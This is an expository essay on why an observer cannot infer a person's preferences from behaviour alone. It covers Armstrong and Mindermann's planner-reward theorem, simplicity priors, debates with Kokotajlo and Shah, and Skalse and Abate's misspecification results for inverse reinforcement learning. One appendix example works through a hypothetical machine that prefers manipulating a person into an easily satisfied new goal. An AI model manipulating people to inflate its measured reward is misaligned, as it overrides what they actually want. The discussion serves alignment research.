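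All these bounds are for the worst case. A helper who thinks R is 99 times as probable as −R can act on R and expect to do well, but that ratio is hard to justify. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because allowing every possible fault leaves no connection between the true reward and the observed one. They then assume that the robot can trust its sensor in some states and that only a limited number of the others are faulty. The equivalent here would be an assumption about planners, and a preference for simple ones is an obvious candidate.

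### A simplicity prior over pairs

It is reasonable to expect simplicity to help, because it solves similar problems elsewhere. Any digits could follow 0101010101, so an observer who considers every continuation equally likely can't predict the next one. An observer who gives more probability to sequences with short programs will expect a 0, because a program that keeps alternating is short. Armstrong writes in his post that he first thought the same idea might identify the right planner-reward pair.

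The Kolmogorov complexity K_L(p, R) of a planner-reward pair is the length, in bits, of the shortest program in the language L that computes both. The prior works as it did for rewards alone, with K_L(p, R) as the description length.

The complexity of a pair depends on the programming language used to measure it. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter for one written in the other, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann note that someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes an enormous program. The simplicity prior would then favour the intended pair, but only because the designer already knew which pair that was. They therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, and acknowledge that defining these is a long-standing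 open problem.

### Pairs that copy the policy

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner-reward pairs, which they call degenerate, that are compatible with any policy π but don't usefully describe what the person wants. Each pair is built by copying the policy into either the planner or the reward.

The indifferent planner p_π returns π whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann combine it with a reward of zero for everything.

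The greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. The reward function R_π gives 1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for any other, so p_g paired with R_π follows π exactly.

For the last pair, define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). The planner −p_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Given −R_π, which is −1 for following π and 0 otherwise, it also follows π exactly.

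The same negation works on the intended pair. This gives five explanations of the person who exercises on Sundays:

| Pair | Planner | Reward | Evenings on which the person makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended, (p, R) | Present-biased | 0.6 for television, 1 for exercise | Monday to Saturday |
| Indifferent, (p_π, 0) | Follows the weekly routine regardless | 0 for everything | None |
| Greedy, (p_g, R_π) | Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for following the routine, 0 for breaking it | None |
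| Anti-greedy, (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following the routine, 0 for breaking it | All seven |
| Negated, (−p, −R) | Present-biased, and picks the worst option by its own weighting | −0.6 for television, −1 for exercise | Sunday |

All five pairs predict the same behaviour every evening, but they imply different ways to help the person. A friend who believed the intended pair would encourage the person to exercise more. One who believed the greedy pair would leave the person alone, and one who believed the negated pair would cancel the Sunday run.

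### Why the degenerate pairs are almost the simplest

Any program for a compatible pair is enough to compute the policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces it. A few more instructions can then turn the policy into a degenerate pair. So the degenerate pairs can't be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

To make this precise, Armstrong and Mindermann define six basic operations:

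- f₁(p) = (p, 0) adds a zero reward to a planner.
- f₂(R) = (p_g, R) adds the greedy planner to a reward.
- f₃(p, R) = p(R) applies a planner to a reward.
- f₄(p, R) = (−p, −R) negates both.
- f₅(π) = p_π builds the indifferent planner from a policy.
- f₆(π) = R_π builds the reward for following a policy.

F₁ applies f₃, f₅ and f₁ in that order, which turns any compatible pair into the indifferent pair. F₂ applies f₃, f₆ and f₂ in that order and produces the greedy pair. F₃ applies F₂ and then negates the result, which produces the anti-greedy pair. F₄ is f₄ alone.

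A language L is c-reasonable if none of these four ever adds more than c bits to the complexity of a pair:

K_L(Fᵢ(p, R)) ≤ K_L(p, R) + c for every pair (p, R) and every i from 1 to 4

Now let (p₀, R₀) be the simplest pair compatible with the person's policy. Since p₀(R₀) = π, applying F₁ to it gives (p_π, 0), and therefore

K_L(p_π, 0) ≤ K_L(p₀, R₀) + c

The same argument with F₂ and F₃ covers the other two degenerate pairs. Each is at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair, as Armstrong and Mindermann set out to prove.

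A language counts as reasonable only if it makes the degenerate pairs simple to build, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that definition. The claim that ordinary languages meet the definition with a small c needs more defence. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that finding the action with the highest reward takes only a loop, a comparison and a stored value, and the other operations seem at least as easy. This is convincing for any language that a programmer would recognise.

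The indifferent planner's program can include the whole of the intended pair, with the present bias and the rewards of 0.6 and 1, and work out each evening's choice from them. The program then outputs this entire calculation as the planner and zero as the reward. The behaviour comes about in the same way as before, but the part that holds the wants is now labelled as part of the planner. Armstrong explains in his post that complexity can move between the planner and the reward without increasing the total.

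### A person's wants and their opposite

The result about negation is separate, and it needs less. If (p, R) is compatible with π, so is (−p, −R), because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. In a c-reasonable language, negating a pair adds at most c bits. Negating it again restores the original, so going back also adds at most c bits. Hence

|K_L(−p, −R) − K_L(p, R)| ≤ c

This holds for every compatible pair, including the intended one, and would hold even if the intended pair were the simplest. An observer who excluded all three degenerate pairs would still have to choose between what the person wants and its exact opposite.

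The prior probability of the negated pair depends on the language used to write the programs. In some languages the pair needs two extra minus signs, which make it slightly less probable. But the present-biased planner looks for the option with the highest weighted reward and its negative looks for the lowest, and programs for the two can be about the same length. Control engineers often write problems in terms of costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, so a language designed for them might make the negated pair the shorter one. The prior would then favour that pair because of the engineers' convention, not because of anything about the person.

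### What "within a constant" allows

A pair whose complexity is within a constant of the simplest pair's can still be far less probable, because each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability. Suppose that turning the simplest pair into the indifferent pair takes 30 more characters, at 8 bits each. The gap is then up to 240 bits, and the simplest pair could be about 10⁷² times as probable as the indifferent one. A more compact language would need fewer bits, but even 20 extra bits could make the simplest pair about a million times as probable.

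The theorem therefore doesn't show that an observer with a simplicity prior will believe a degenerate pair. That also requires the intended pair to be more complex than the degenerate ones by a clear margin. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this separately and informally, and label it a conjecture.

The reviewer who noticed the borrowed theorem also raised this problem. In the draft, a constant C had to satisfy several inequalities and had no upper limit, so it could be large. The draft proved that the degenerate pairs belonged to a set of simple pairs, but the size of that set grew exponentially with C. The reviewer expected the central claim to survive but wanted more rigorous support for it. The published version uses the tidier definition above, but it still gives no figure for c and counts a language as reasonable if its c is one "that we feel is intuitively low enough".

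The requirement of "comparable complexity" has a similar weakness. In the published paper, two pairs are comparable if their complexities differ by at most c, and the reader has to decide which values of c are small. This choice seems harmless for negation, since a pair and its negative differ by a few symbols at most, but it matters more for the degenerate pairs.

### Why more environments do not help

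When the observer knows the planner, the remaining ambiguity about the reward is fairly mild. For a noisy demonstrator, it comes mainly from potential shaping, which can't turn a reward into its negative unless the agent is equally likely to take every action. Observing the agent in a second environment can remove most of this ambiguity, because the known planner connects the agent's choices in the two environments.

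An unknown planner breaks that connection. Consider the noisy person from the start, who gets 1.5 from television and 2 from exercise, and gives later rewards weights of 0.25, 0.225 and so on. When the reward for exercise is one step away, the log-odds of television are 1. Delaying it by another step makes them 1.05, and a third step makes them about 1.10. Suppose the observer assumes an ordinary discount factor of 0.9 and solves the first two equations:

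x − 0.9y = 1

x − 0.81y = 1.05

The solution is x = 1.5 and y = 0.56. It also correctly predicts the third result and the result for every longer delay, so repeating the experiment with longer delays would never reveal a mistake. But television is the better choice under the inferred reward (1.5 against 0.5), while exercise is better under the true reward (1.8 against 1.5).

A better experiment would make the benefit of exercise immediate. The present-biased person would then watch television 38% of the time, while someone with ordinary discounting and the inferred reward would watch it 72% of the time. That result would rule out ordinary discounting by itself, but not the inferred reward. The observer could keep y = 0.56 by supposing that the person discounts normally but gives exercise 3.6 times its proper weight when its benefit is immediate. If any planner is allowed, each new environment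 adds an unknown as well as an equation.

The argument generalises to multiple environments if the planner can depend on the environment as well as the reward. The indifferent planner can then store a policy for each environment and ignore the reward in all of them, so every reward fits everything the observer has seen. Likewise, if (p, R) fits the behaviour in every environment, (−p, −R) does too. The greedy pair needs a small change. A person may act differently in the same state when the environment changes, and one reward function R_π can't reward both actions, so the observer has to treat the environment as part of the state. This is natural, since the state is supposed to include everything that affects what happens next.

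Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of unidentifiability to Amin and Singh's two, for agents whose rationality is unknown. Experiments may never resolve this ambiguity, just as they can't determine the scale of the rewards. But unlike the scale, it can reverse conclusions about what anyone should do.

### Priors that count computing time

The greedy pair's program is short but inefficient. To find the best action, the greedy planner computes the reward of every action, and each computation requires running the whole policy. If there are 16 actions, it runs the policy 16 times to make one choice. A prior that also penalised slow programs might therefore exclude the greedy pair.

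Armstrong and Mindermann consider this objection in an appendix. They use two measures that add computing time to length:

Kt_L(p, R) = min [l(α_p) + l(α_R) + log t]

KT_L(p, R) = min [l(α_p) + l(α_R) + t]

α_p and α_R are programs for the planner and the reward, l is the length of a program, and t is the time taken to apply the planner to the reward. The minimum is over all such programs. Kt goes back to work by Leonid Levin in 1984. If the logarithm is to base 2, doubling the running time adds one bit, so running the policy 16 times instead of once adds only four bits. KT penalises running time much more heavily, adding one bit for every step. If the policy takes a million steps, the greedy pair's complexity would be about 15 million bits higher than that of a pair that ran the policy once.

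Neither measure helps against the indifferent pair. Its planner does not use the reward, so it needs only the time it takes to run the policy. It can even run the policy by doing the same calculation as the intended pair, and then it takes almost exactly as long.

The greedy pair also survives under the extra assumption that a planner can read the reward's program as well as query it for values. Armstrong and Mindermann then write the reward R_π as a recognisable wrapper around the policy's program, and modify the greedy planner to check for this wrapper first. If the planner finds the wrapper, it runs the policy once and does what the policy prescribes. Otherwise, it compares rewards as before. The modified planner always gives the same answers as the original but is about as fast as the policy. The anti-greedy pair works in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof,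 and a critic could reasonably refuse to let planners read source code, but the indifferent pair doesn't depend on this argument.

Some people have suggested penalising the complexity of only the planner or only the reward. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward, and the greedy pair has one of the simplest planners, so either penalty would make the problem worse. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them. For instance, the person might follow the routine with no reward from Monday to Wednesday, and greedily pursue a reward for following it for the rest of the week. Changing when the switch happens can divide the complexity between the planner and the reward in any proportion. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most such suggestions seem to come from a wish to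 escape the theorem, not from an understanding of planners and rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that no form of simplicity seems to be enough, which goes further than their proofs. When the AI Alignment Forum republished Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah added a note that the argument is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every kind of regularisation (penalising complicated answers), though he still found it suggestive. The argument does extend immediately to the penalties on reward size in the previous section. Zero is the smallest reward, and it fits any behaviour when paired with the indifferent planner. If the observer rules out that planner, the penalty still can't distinguish R from −R, because they are the same size.

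## Whether the intended explanation could still be the simplest

The proofs in the last section do not rule out that the intended pair is itself the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann deny this in their Conjecture 9, which states that in a reasonable language, the complexity of a reasonable pair "is not close to minimal" among the pairs that fit a human policy.

A reasonable pair here is one that agrees with human judgements about rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann don't define "reasonable" more exactly. They note that an exact definition would probably solve the whole problem, because a computer could then search for the pair that best met it.

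### Why the intended pair looks complicated

People's biases are very detailed. In work by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A complete planner has to include the size of this effect on this particular person for every kind of good, including that it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair also determines how much the person loses through their mistakes in every possible state. People judge each other's mistakes so easily that they don't notice how much information this takes. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this ability to social skills, which are easy to use but very hard to program.

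This is a good argument that the intended pair is long, but the conjecture requires it to be longer than the shortest compatible pair. The policy is also detailed. If a high number makes someone bid £2 more for chocolate and £1 more for wine, any compatible pair must reproduce both increases.

A better argument is that a pair matching somebody's judgement contains information that the policy lacks. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence of this from psychology. Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, where common choices between gambles break a standard axiom of rational choice. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of questions can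 affect what people say about their own values. The pair thus contains information about the judge's culture and personality, and about how the question was put.

The simplest pair therefore can't match every judge's choice, but it could still match one judge's. Specifying one pair out of a million usually takes about 20 bits, but the instruction "take the shortest" specifies one in a few words.

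Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument is that people have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without success. Economists tried assuming that people choose what they want, but people who fail to reach a goal didn't necessarily want to fail. John Rawls proposed reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgements until the two agree, but philosophers still dispute what this involves. Armstrong and Mindermann call the failure to find a rule indicative, not a proof. This failure is weak evidence because nobody has ever had a person's complete policy to work from.

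### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo responded to the conjecture with the rival Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, under which the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. If this is true, the shortest program for the policy applies the intended planner to the intended reward. The indifferent planner would have to contain that program, plus a few instructions that relabel the result as a planner, so a search through programs in order of length would reach the intended pair first.

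Kokotajlo claims that this hypothesis is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove, and that their informal arguments barely count against it, though he does not believe it himself. The intended pair can be very complicated and still be the simplest available, because every other way of generating the policy also contains more information than the policy does.

The hypothesis looks false for the person who exercises on Sundays, because "Exercise on Sunday, otherwise watch television" is shorter than a present-biased planner with two rewards. But a real policy covers far more than one week, and an explanation in terms of wants and weaknesses can easily be shorter than a list of all the choices. Suppose the policy covers 10,000 choices between pairs of activities, drawn from 100 activities with various delays. Listing the choices takes 10,000 bits. If each activity's reward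 takes 10 bits and the present-biased planner takes 500, the intended planner and rewards reproduce the same choices in 1,500 bits.

However, an explanation that labels the parts differently can shorten the program in the same way. An observer could move the planner's discount on delayed rewards into the reward function, and describe someone who wants delayed things a quarter as much as immediate ones and never makes a mistake. The calculation is the same and the program is about as long. Neither program contains the other, so which one is shorter may depend on quirks of the programming language.

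Rohin Shah raised a similar doubt. He argued that if N pairs are about as complex as the correct one, the correct one has about a 1 in N chance of being the shortest, unless something connects correctness to simplicity. Kokotajlo replied that theories can be about as complex as each other without being equally complex, since a theory with a needless twist is always longer than the same theory without it. His reply applies to pairs that add a twist, but a pair can move the boundary between planner and reward without adding one.

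### The cost of saying what is a mistake

Armstrong's main reply to Kokotajlo uses a bias function B, which gives the size of the person's mistake in each state. The degenerate pairs have trivial bias functions, with no mistakes or the same mistake everywhere, but the intended pair has a complicated one. Anyone who has the intended pair can compute both the policy π and B, so the pair must be at least about as complex as the two together:

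K(p, R) ≥ K(π, B) ≈ K(π) + K(B | π⋆)

Both relations hold up to a small constant. Here π⋆ is the shortest program for the policy, and K(B | π⋆) is the number of extra bits needed to obtain B from it. In Armstrong's analogy, a compressed file that unpacks into two pictures must be larger than one that unpacks into the first picture alone, unless the second can be worked out from the first.

Kokotajlo objected that this begs the question, and he is right about the mathematics. If the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, then π⋆ already contains that pair, and a few instructions are enough to compute B from it. K(B | π⋆) is then close to zero, so assuming that it is large means assuming that the intended pair is not the shortest.

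Armstrong accepted that a simple route from the policy to B might exist, but said that someone would have to find it, and that the failure to find one is evidence that none exists. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody could have tried the route that would work if Kokotajlo's hypothesis were true. That route is to find the shortest program for the policy and read the pair off it, and no general procedure finds shortest programs.

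The dispute had come up before publication, when a reviewer said that Armstrong and Mindermann's draft made the strong and unjustified assumption that the bias function stays complex when the policy is known. The reviewer found their response convincing and raised the paper's score.

Armstrong later restated the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*: biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so an observer needs information from elsewhere. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives an example. A person bids for milk or dark chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. The announcer mentions a random number before each bid. Suppose the person bids about £8 for milk and £5 for dark, and moves each bid by £1 towards the number.

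The shift of £1 could be an anchoring bias, or the person could enjoy naming a price close to a number they have just heard. The preference for milk has three explanations:

- The person prefers milk chocolate.
- The person prefers dark, but the announcer calls milk "sweet" and dark "sour", and these words distort each bid by £3.
- The person prefers the taste of dark, but really does enjoy chocolate more when someone calls it sweet and less when someone calls it sour.

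Together these make six planner-reward pairs that all produce the same policy. A friend who wants to give the person an unlabelled chocolate bar should buy milk chocolate if the first explanation is right and dark chocolate otherwise.

An experimenter could let the person choose the random number. Someone who enjoys naming prices near that number would ask for a low one, so they could enjoy bidding low. Someone who knows about their anchoring bias would ask for the number they meant to bid anyway. But Armstrong points out that this test relies on hidden assumptions, such as that people want money and can sometimes notice their own biases. Without them, an observer can explain any result by adding another taste. He also expects "this person is fully rational" to remain the simplest explanation however many experiments one runs. This repeats Conjecture 9, which is no better supported here.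 The example does show that the bids alone don't contain enough information to choose among the six.

### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo also argued that if Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning showed that Occam's razor can't find a person's wants, it would equally show that the razor can't find the laws of physics, which few philosophers of science would accept. Physicists explain the events of the universe, E, by applying laws L to initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This split also has degenerate versions, in which the initial conditions are empty and the laws list everything that happens, or the initial conditions list everything and the laws do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest pair that gives E. The true laws and conditions are also complicated and contain information that the events don't, and physicists haven't found them despite a long search.

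Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict events, which corresponds to finding the policy. With unlimited data and computing power, they would complete that task. But an observer who could predict a person perfectly would still have to separate the person's wants from their mistakes.

But physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances. Kokotajlo asked whether anyone would have launched a nuclear weapon if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. If the laws just list the actual events, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so the laws imply that publishing the codes would have been harmless.

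Shah agreed that such questions require a split, and accepted that in physics too, a pair chosen only for its brevity and its fit to the data probably couldn't answer them. If it could, he thought, it would be because the universe really does run on simple laws that hold whatever the starting point. But he would be astonished if people really had a reward in their heads that drove what they do.

Another commenter pointed out perhaps the most useful difference, which is that a law of physics applies at every moment, so a single history contains many examples of what the law does with different inputs, but a planner has only one reward to work on, the person's own. The policy shows what this person would do in any situation, but not what the same planner would do with a different reward. To learn that, the observer would have to see the planner act on other known rewards.

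Armstrong's remaining reply was that the negation result holds even if Kokotajlo is right about everything else. Kokotajlo answered that any theory can be inverted so that the changes cancel out, so Armstrong's argument would discredit Occam's razor everywhere. Physics does have such inverted theories, but they are harmless because they make the same predictions as the originals. But a helper who adopts the negated pair will act only on the pair's reward, and so do the opposite of what the person wants.

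Conjecture 9 remains unproven, and Kokotajlo's objection to the arguments for it is largely right. The warning against relying on simplicity still holds, because it depends only on there being planner-reward pairs of similar length with different rewards. Kokotajlo himself suspects that Occam's razor is not enough.

### Speech, brains and evolution

A later commenter thought that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved the wrong theorem, because observers have more evidence about people than their choices. People also say that they would be exercising instead of watching television if they were more rational, and that they certainly want something. An explanation consistent with these statements couldn't use an empty reward. An observer studying an alien mind could also consider how it evolved.

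Armstrong answered that speech is behavior, so the policy already includes it. The indifferent planner produces the sentence "I wish I exercised more" along with everything else, and the greedy pair rewards the person for saying it. The observer has to assume that the sentence is roughly true to treat it as evidence of what the person wants. People don't always assume this. In Kokotajlo's example, someone claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and gives to ineffective causes. Many people would conclude that this person wants to look caring, which is the simpler explanation.

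Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, extends the point to psychology papers, fiction and everyone's behaviour. An observer could predict all of it and still treat it as the actions of fully rational people, much as one might treat a dishonest politician's speech. Armstrong quotes Herodotus, who wrote that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader would ask whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how war has changed since, but such a reader already has a good idea of what preferences and biases are.

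Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic case. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples are enough. A machine told that anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational forms roughly the right categories, and can then learn from everything people have written about themselves. In the pessimistic case, wants and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Anchoring, for instance, is very like a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. The machine's categories then fit the labelled examples but misclassify other cases, and more intelligence wouldn't help, because the examples don't determine the right categories. Which case is true is partly an empirical question. Machines' growing ability to interpret human language doesn't by itself answer it, because a machine could understand the word "bias" and still classify hard cases differently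 from the people it serves.

In a comment on that post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same preferences underlie both, any difference must come from bias. For someone who watches television but approves of exercise, the bias would be in either the behavior or the approval. The observer still has to decide which, and people may approve of exercise partly because it sounds respectable. Martin expected this method to reduce the number of assumptions but not eliminate them.

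*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result among the reasons why demonstrations may not be enough. Asking people to compare outcomes, as developers of language models do, also requires an assumed planner. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) warn that a poor planner risks producing a poor reward. They studied whether one can influence people to express their preferences in line with a chosen model, so that their answers better fit the assumed planner.

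Some researchers explain biases as efficient uses of limited thinking in the environments where humans evolved. These explanations could also help show which planners are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann object that using them this way would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for, which is not true of people who use contraception.

### Normative assumptions

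People can judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Since the impossibility results apply to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and weren't learned from observation. These "normative assumptions", as the paper calls them, are about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Examples are "anchoring is a bias" and "people usually mean what they say".

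An appendix to the paper illustrates an assumption about what happens inside a person's head. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one of the 990 hands Bob could have beats hers, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, which means matching his bet so that they compare hands, or fold and give up. She calls.

She may want to win money, and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have judged from his confidence that he has the one better hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites, and Alice is rational under both, given her estimate. Her action can't show which is right, but the steps that led to it might:

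| | Estimates her chance of winning from | Calls if that chance is |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants money | The cards | Above 50% |
| Alice wants Bob | Bob's behaviour | Below 50% |

An observer who could read Alice's algorithm would know which she wanted, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really stood for her chance of winning. If Alice were human, the observer would have to work out what patterns of activity in her brain stand for, which is known as the symbol grounding problem. The brain may also have no part that corresponds to preferences. And the observer must still assume that Alice wants whatever this kind of calculation aims at. In practice, the observer would watch Alice play when she knew Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people who interpret such evidence are already making many normative assumptions.

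Another appendix shows why a machine that acts on its conclusions needs some of these assumptions. Suppose it can leave a person alone or manipulate them into pursuing a new goal, Rᵃ, that is very easy to achieve. Let ε be the probability it gives to the idea that the manipulated person really wants the new goal. If the person was rational to begin with, leaving them alone is worth V⋆_R, and manipulating them is worth

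ε × V⋆_Rᵃ + (1 − ε) × (value by R of pursuing Rᵃ)

Suppose the person's ordinary life is worth 0.1 a step under their own reward R. Pursuing the new goal would be worth 1 a step under that goal's reward, but only 0.095 under R. With ε at only 1%, manipulation is worth 0.104 a step, so the machine prefers it. A rule against treating behaviour after manipulation as evidence of what someone wants would prevent this, but the machine can't learn that rule from behaviour.

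Armstrong later developed a research agenda for supplying such assumptions. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the machine does most of the inferring and people build in the right assumptions. The central assumption is that wants exist in people's mental models. If someone imagines being rich instead of poor, with everything else the same, and prefers being rich, that is a partial preference. Armstrong acknowledges that this definition is a choice and that no fact about the world requires it.

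The machine would find these preferences by asking short hypothetical questions that disturb the person's state of mind as little as possible. It would weight each preference by its strength, adjust the weights for what the person wants to want (such as being more generous), and add them up. Because the definition refers to mental models, a planner-reward pair that only reproduces the person's behaviour no longer qualifies. The plan depends on solving the symbol grounding problem well enough and on extending preferences to unfamiliar cases. One reader valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell which physical systems have them, and doubted that standard machine learning could help. Armstrong agreed that it could not yet do this. He put the chance that the whole approach would lead to safe AI at 10% or a little more.

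### A fact about a person or a stance towards them

This raises the question of whether there is a true planner-reward pair for the observer to find. A reader, Veedrac, objected to the negation result, arguing that a person who competently pursues good outcomes is physically different from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Simplicity might therefore distinguish the two people even if it can't distinguish the formulas that describe them.

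In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong replies that "this person has these preferences" is an interpretation people adopt for a purpose, not a fact about the world. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one treats something as a rational agent in order to predict it. This works well for a chess program and badly for a planet. Armstrong's preference stance is instead meant to work out what would satisfy someone, and the best interpretation for prediction need not be the best for that.

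Armstrong thinks that people find one interpretation of human behavior natural because they understand others by imagining themselves in their place. Human brains already have the machinery to do this easily. For a machine without it, the same interpretation could be very complicated. Similarly, "Thor is angry" seems a simple explanation of lightning only to someone who already knows what anger is. Armstrong concludes that a superintelligent machine could predict and manipulate people perfectly and still believe, without being wrong, that they are fully rational.

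That last step goes too far if some facts about the mind are relevant. Whether Alice worked from the cards or from Bob's behaviour is a fact about Alice, so an account of her can get it wrong. But facts of this kind don't always determine what to call a want. If a neuroscientist found the exact circuit that makes a person smoke while wishing to quit, someone would still have to decide whether the craving is one of the person's wants or an obstacle to them, and the person may have the best claim to decide.

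A reward function may also be the wrong way to represent what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values can't be measured on a common scale. If a person can't say how much friendship is worth in money, the reason may be that no such number exists, but an observer who insists on a single reward function will produce one anyway.

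## What happens when the assumed planner is wrong

Fixing the planner avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility results, but the chosen planner is almost certainly wrong in some respect. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano argued that nobody knows how to work out what a person wants, even with unlimited computing power and a complete record of what the person would do in every situation, because doing so requires a good model of the person's mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans added that a wrong model can still predict behaviour well.

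They did not work out how wrong a planner can be before it matters. Skalse and Abate argue that if a mostly accurate planner leads to a mostly accurate reward, advances in psychology will gradually solve the problem, but that if a slight error in the planner can cause a large error in the reward, the problem may be insurmountable in practice. Researchers have proved theorems that seem to support each possibility.

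### What it means to tolerate an error

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that a true planner p turns the person's reward R into a policy. The observer assumes a different planner, p₀, and finds a reward R̂ that would produce the same policy:

p₀(R̂) = p(R)

The observer has unlimited data, so sampling error plays no part. The assumed planner p₀ is robust to misspecification with p if it meets four conditions:

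- Whenever p₀(R̂) = p(R), the rewards R̂ and R are equivalent.
- Whenever p₀(R₁) = p₀(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. In other words, p₀ would give the right answer if it were correct. This excludes planners that succeed only by luck.
- p₀ can produce every policy that p can, so the observer never sees behaviour that p₀ makes impossible.
- p₀ and p give different policies for at least one reward.

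Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, which is enough for a helper who can follow the best policy. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the best policy is unavailable. Either standard must hold for every reward the person might have, so a single failure makes a planner non-robust.

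### Which errors the standard planners tolerate

| Assumed planner | It gives the right optimal policies if | It gives the right ranking of all policies if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The person really is optimal and takes every optimal action | No condition guarantees this |
| Boltzmann rationality | The person's likeliest actions are always the best ones | The person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
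| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition is known | The person maximises causal entropy, with any α |

An observer who assumes that a person plans optimally will infer a reward under which the observed actions, and no others, are optimal. If the person's planner differs at all from the optimal one, then for at least one true reward the observed actions will not be exactly the optimal ones, and the inferred reward will have the wrong optimal policies.

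Assuming Boltzmann rationality works under much weaker conditions. The inferred reward always makes the person's most likely action the best one, so the observer finds the correct optimal policies whenever that action really is best. The other probabilities can follow any pattern, as long as none is zero. For example, a person might choose the best of three options 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time, however bad they are. The observer would misjudge how bad those options are but still recommend the right one.

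The observer is sure to get the full ranking of policies right only if the error is in the value of the constant β. The wrong β makes every reward too large or too small by the same factor, which doesn't change the order of the policies. But the true β has to be the same in every state. If someone chooses carefully at work and carelessly at home, the observer will exaggerate the importance of work relative to home and may get trade-offs between them wrong.

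Maximum causal entropy tolerates a wrong α for the same reason. But its most likely action is not always the best one, so it is not interchangeable with Boltzmann rationality. Suppose television gives a reward of 1, and exercise leads one step later to a choice between running and swimming, each also worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, exercise is worth 0.9, so television is better. But a person who follows the maximum causal entropy planner with α = 1 adds a bonus for randomness, values exercise at 0.9 × (1 + 0.69) = 1.52, and chooses it 63% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that exercise is better.

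The present-biased person described at the start also violates the Boltzmann condition, because they usually choose television even though exercise is better for them. With x = 1.5, they watch television on most evenings if y is below 6, but exercise is the better choice if y is above 1.67. A Boltzmann observer will therefore recommend the wrong activity whenever y is between 1.67 and 6. Outside that range, the observer recommends the right activity despite being wrong about the planner.

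None of the three planners is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove this for any planner whose behaviour doesn't change under potential shaping or redistribution of the reward, which includes almost any planner with a constant discount rate. For the discount factor, they also assume that actions have some effect on what happens next. They found the result about discounting surprising, since researchers usually pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and often can't check it afterwards. In 2023 they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct ranking, but in 2024 they showed that it might not.

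### The STARC distance

To say that two reward functions are nearly the same, we need a distance between them. The Euclidean distance between their lists of values would be misleading. Doubling every reward can move a reward function a long way without changing the ranking of policies. R and −R are also close together if all their values are tiny, even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

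Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison. It takes three steps:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from R only by shaping and redistribution, find the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by the square root of that sum, unless the sum is zero. Call the result s(R).
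3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results: d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖.

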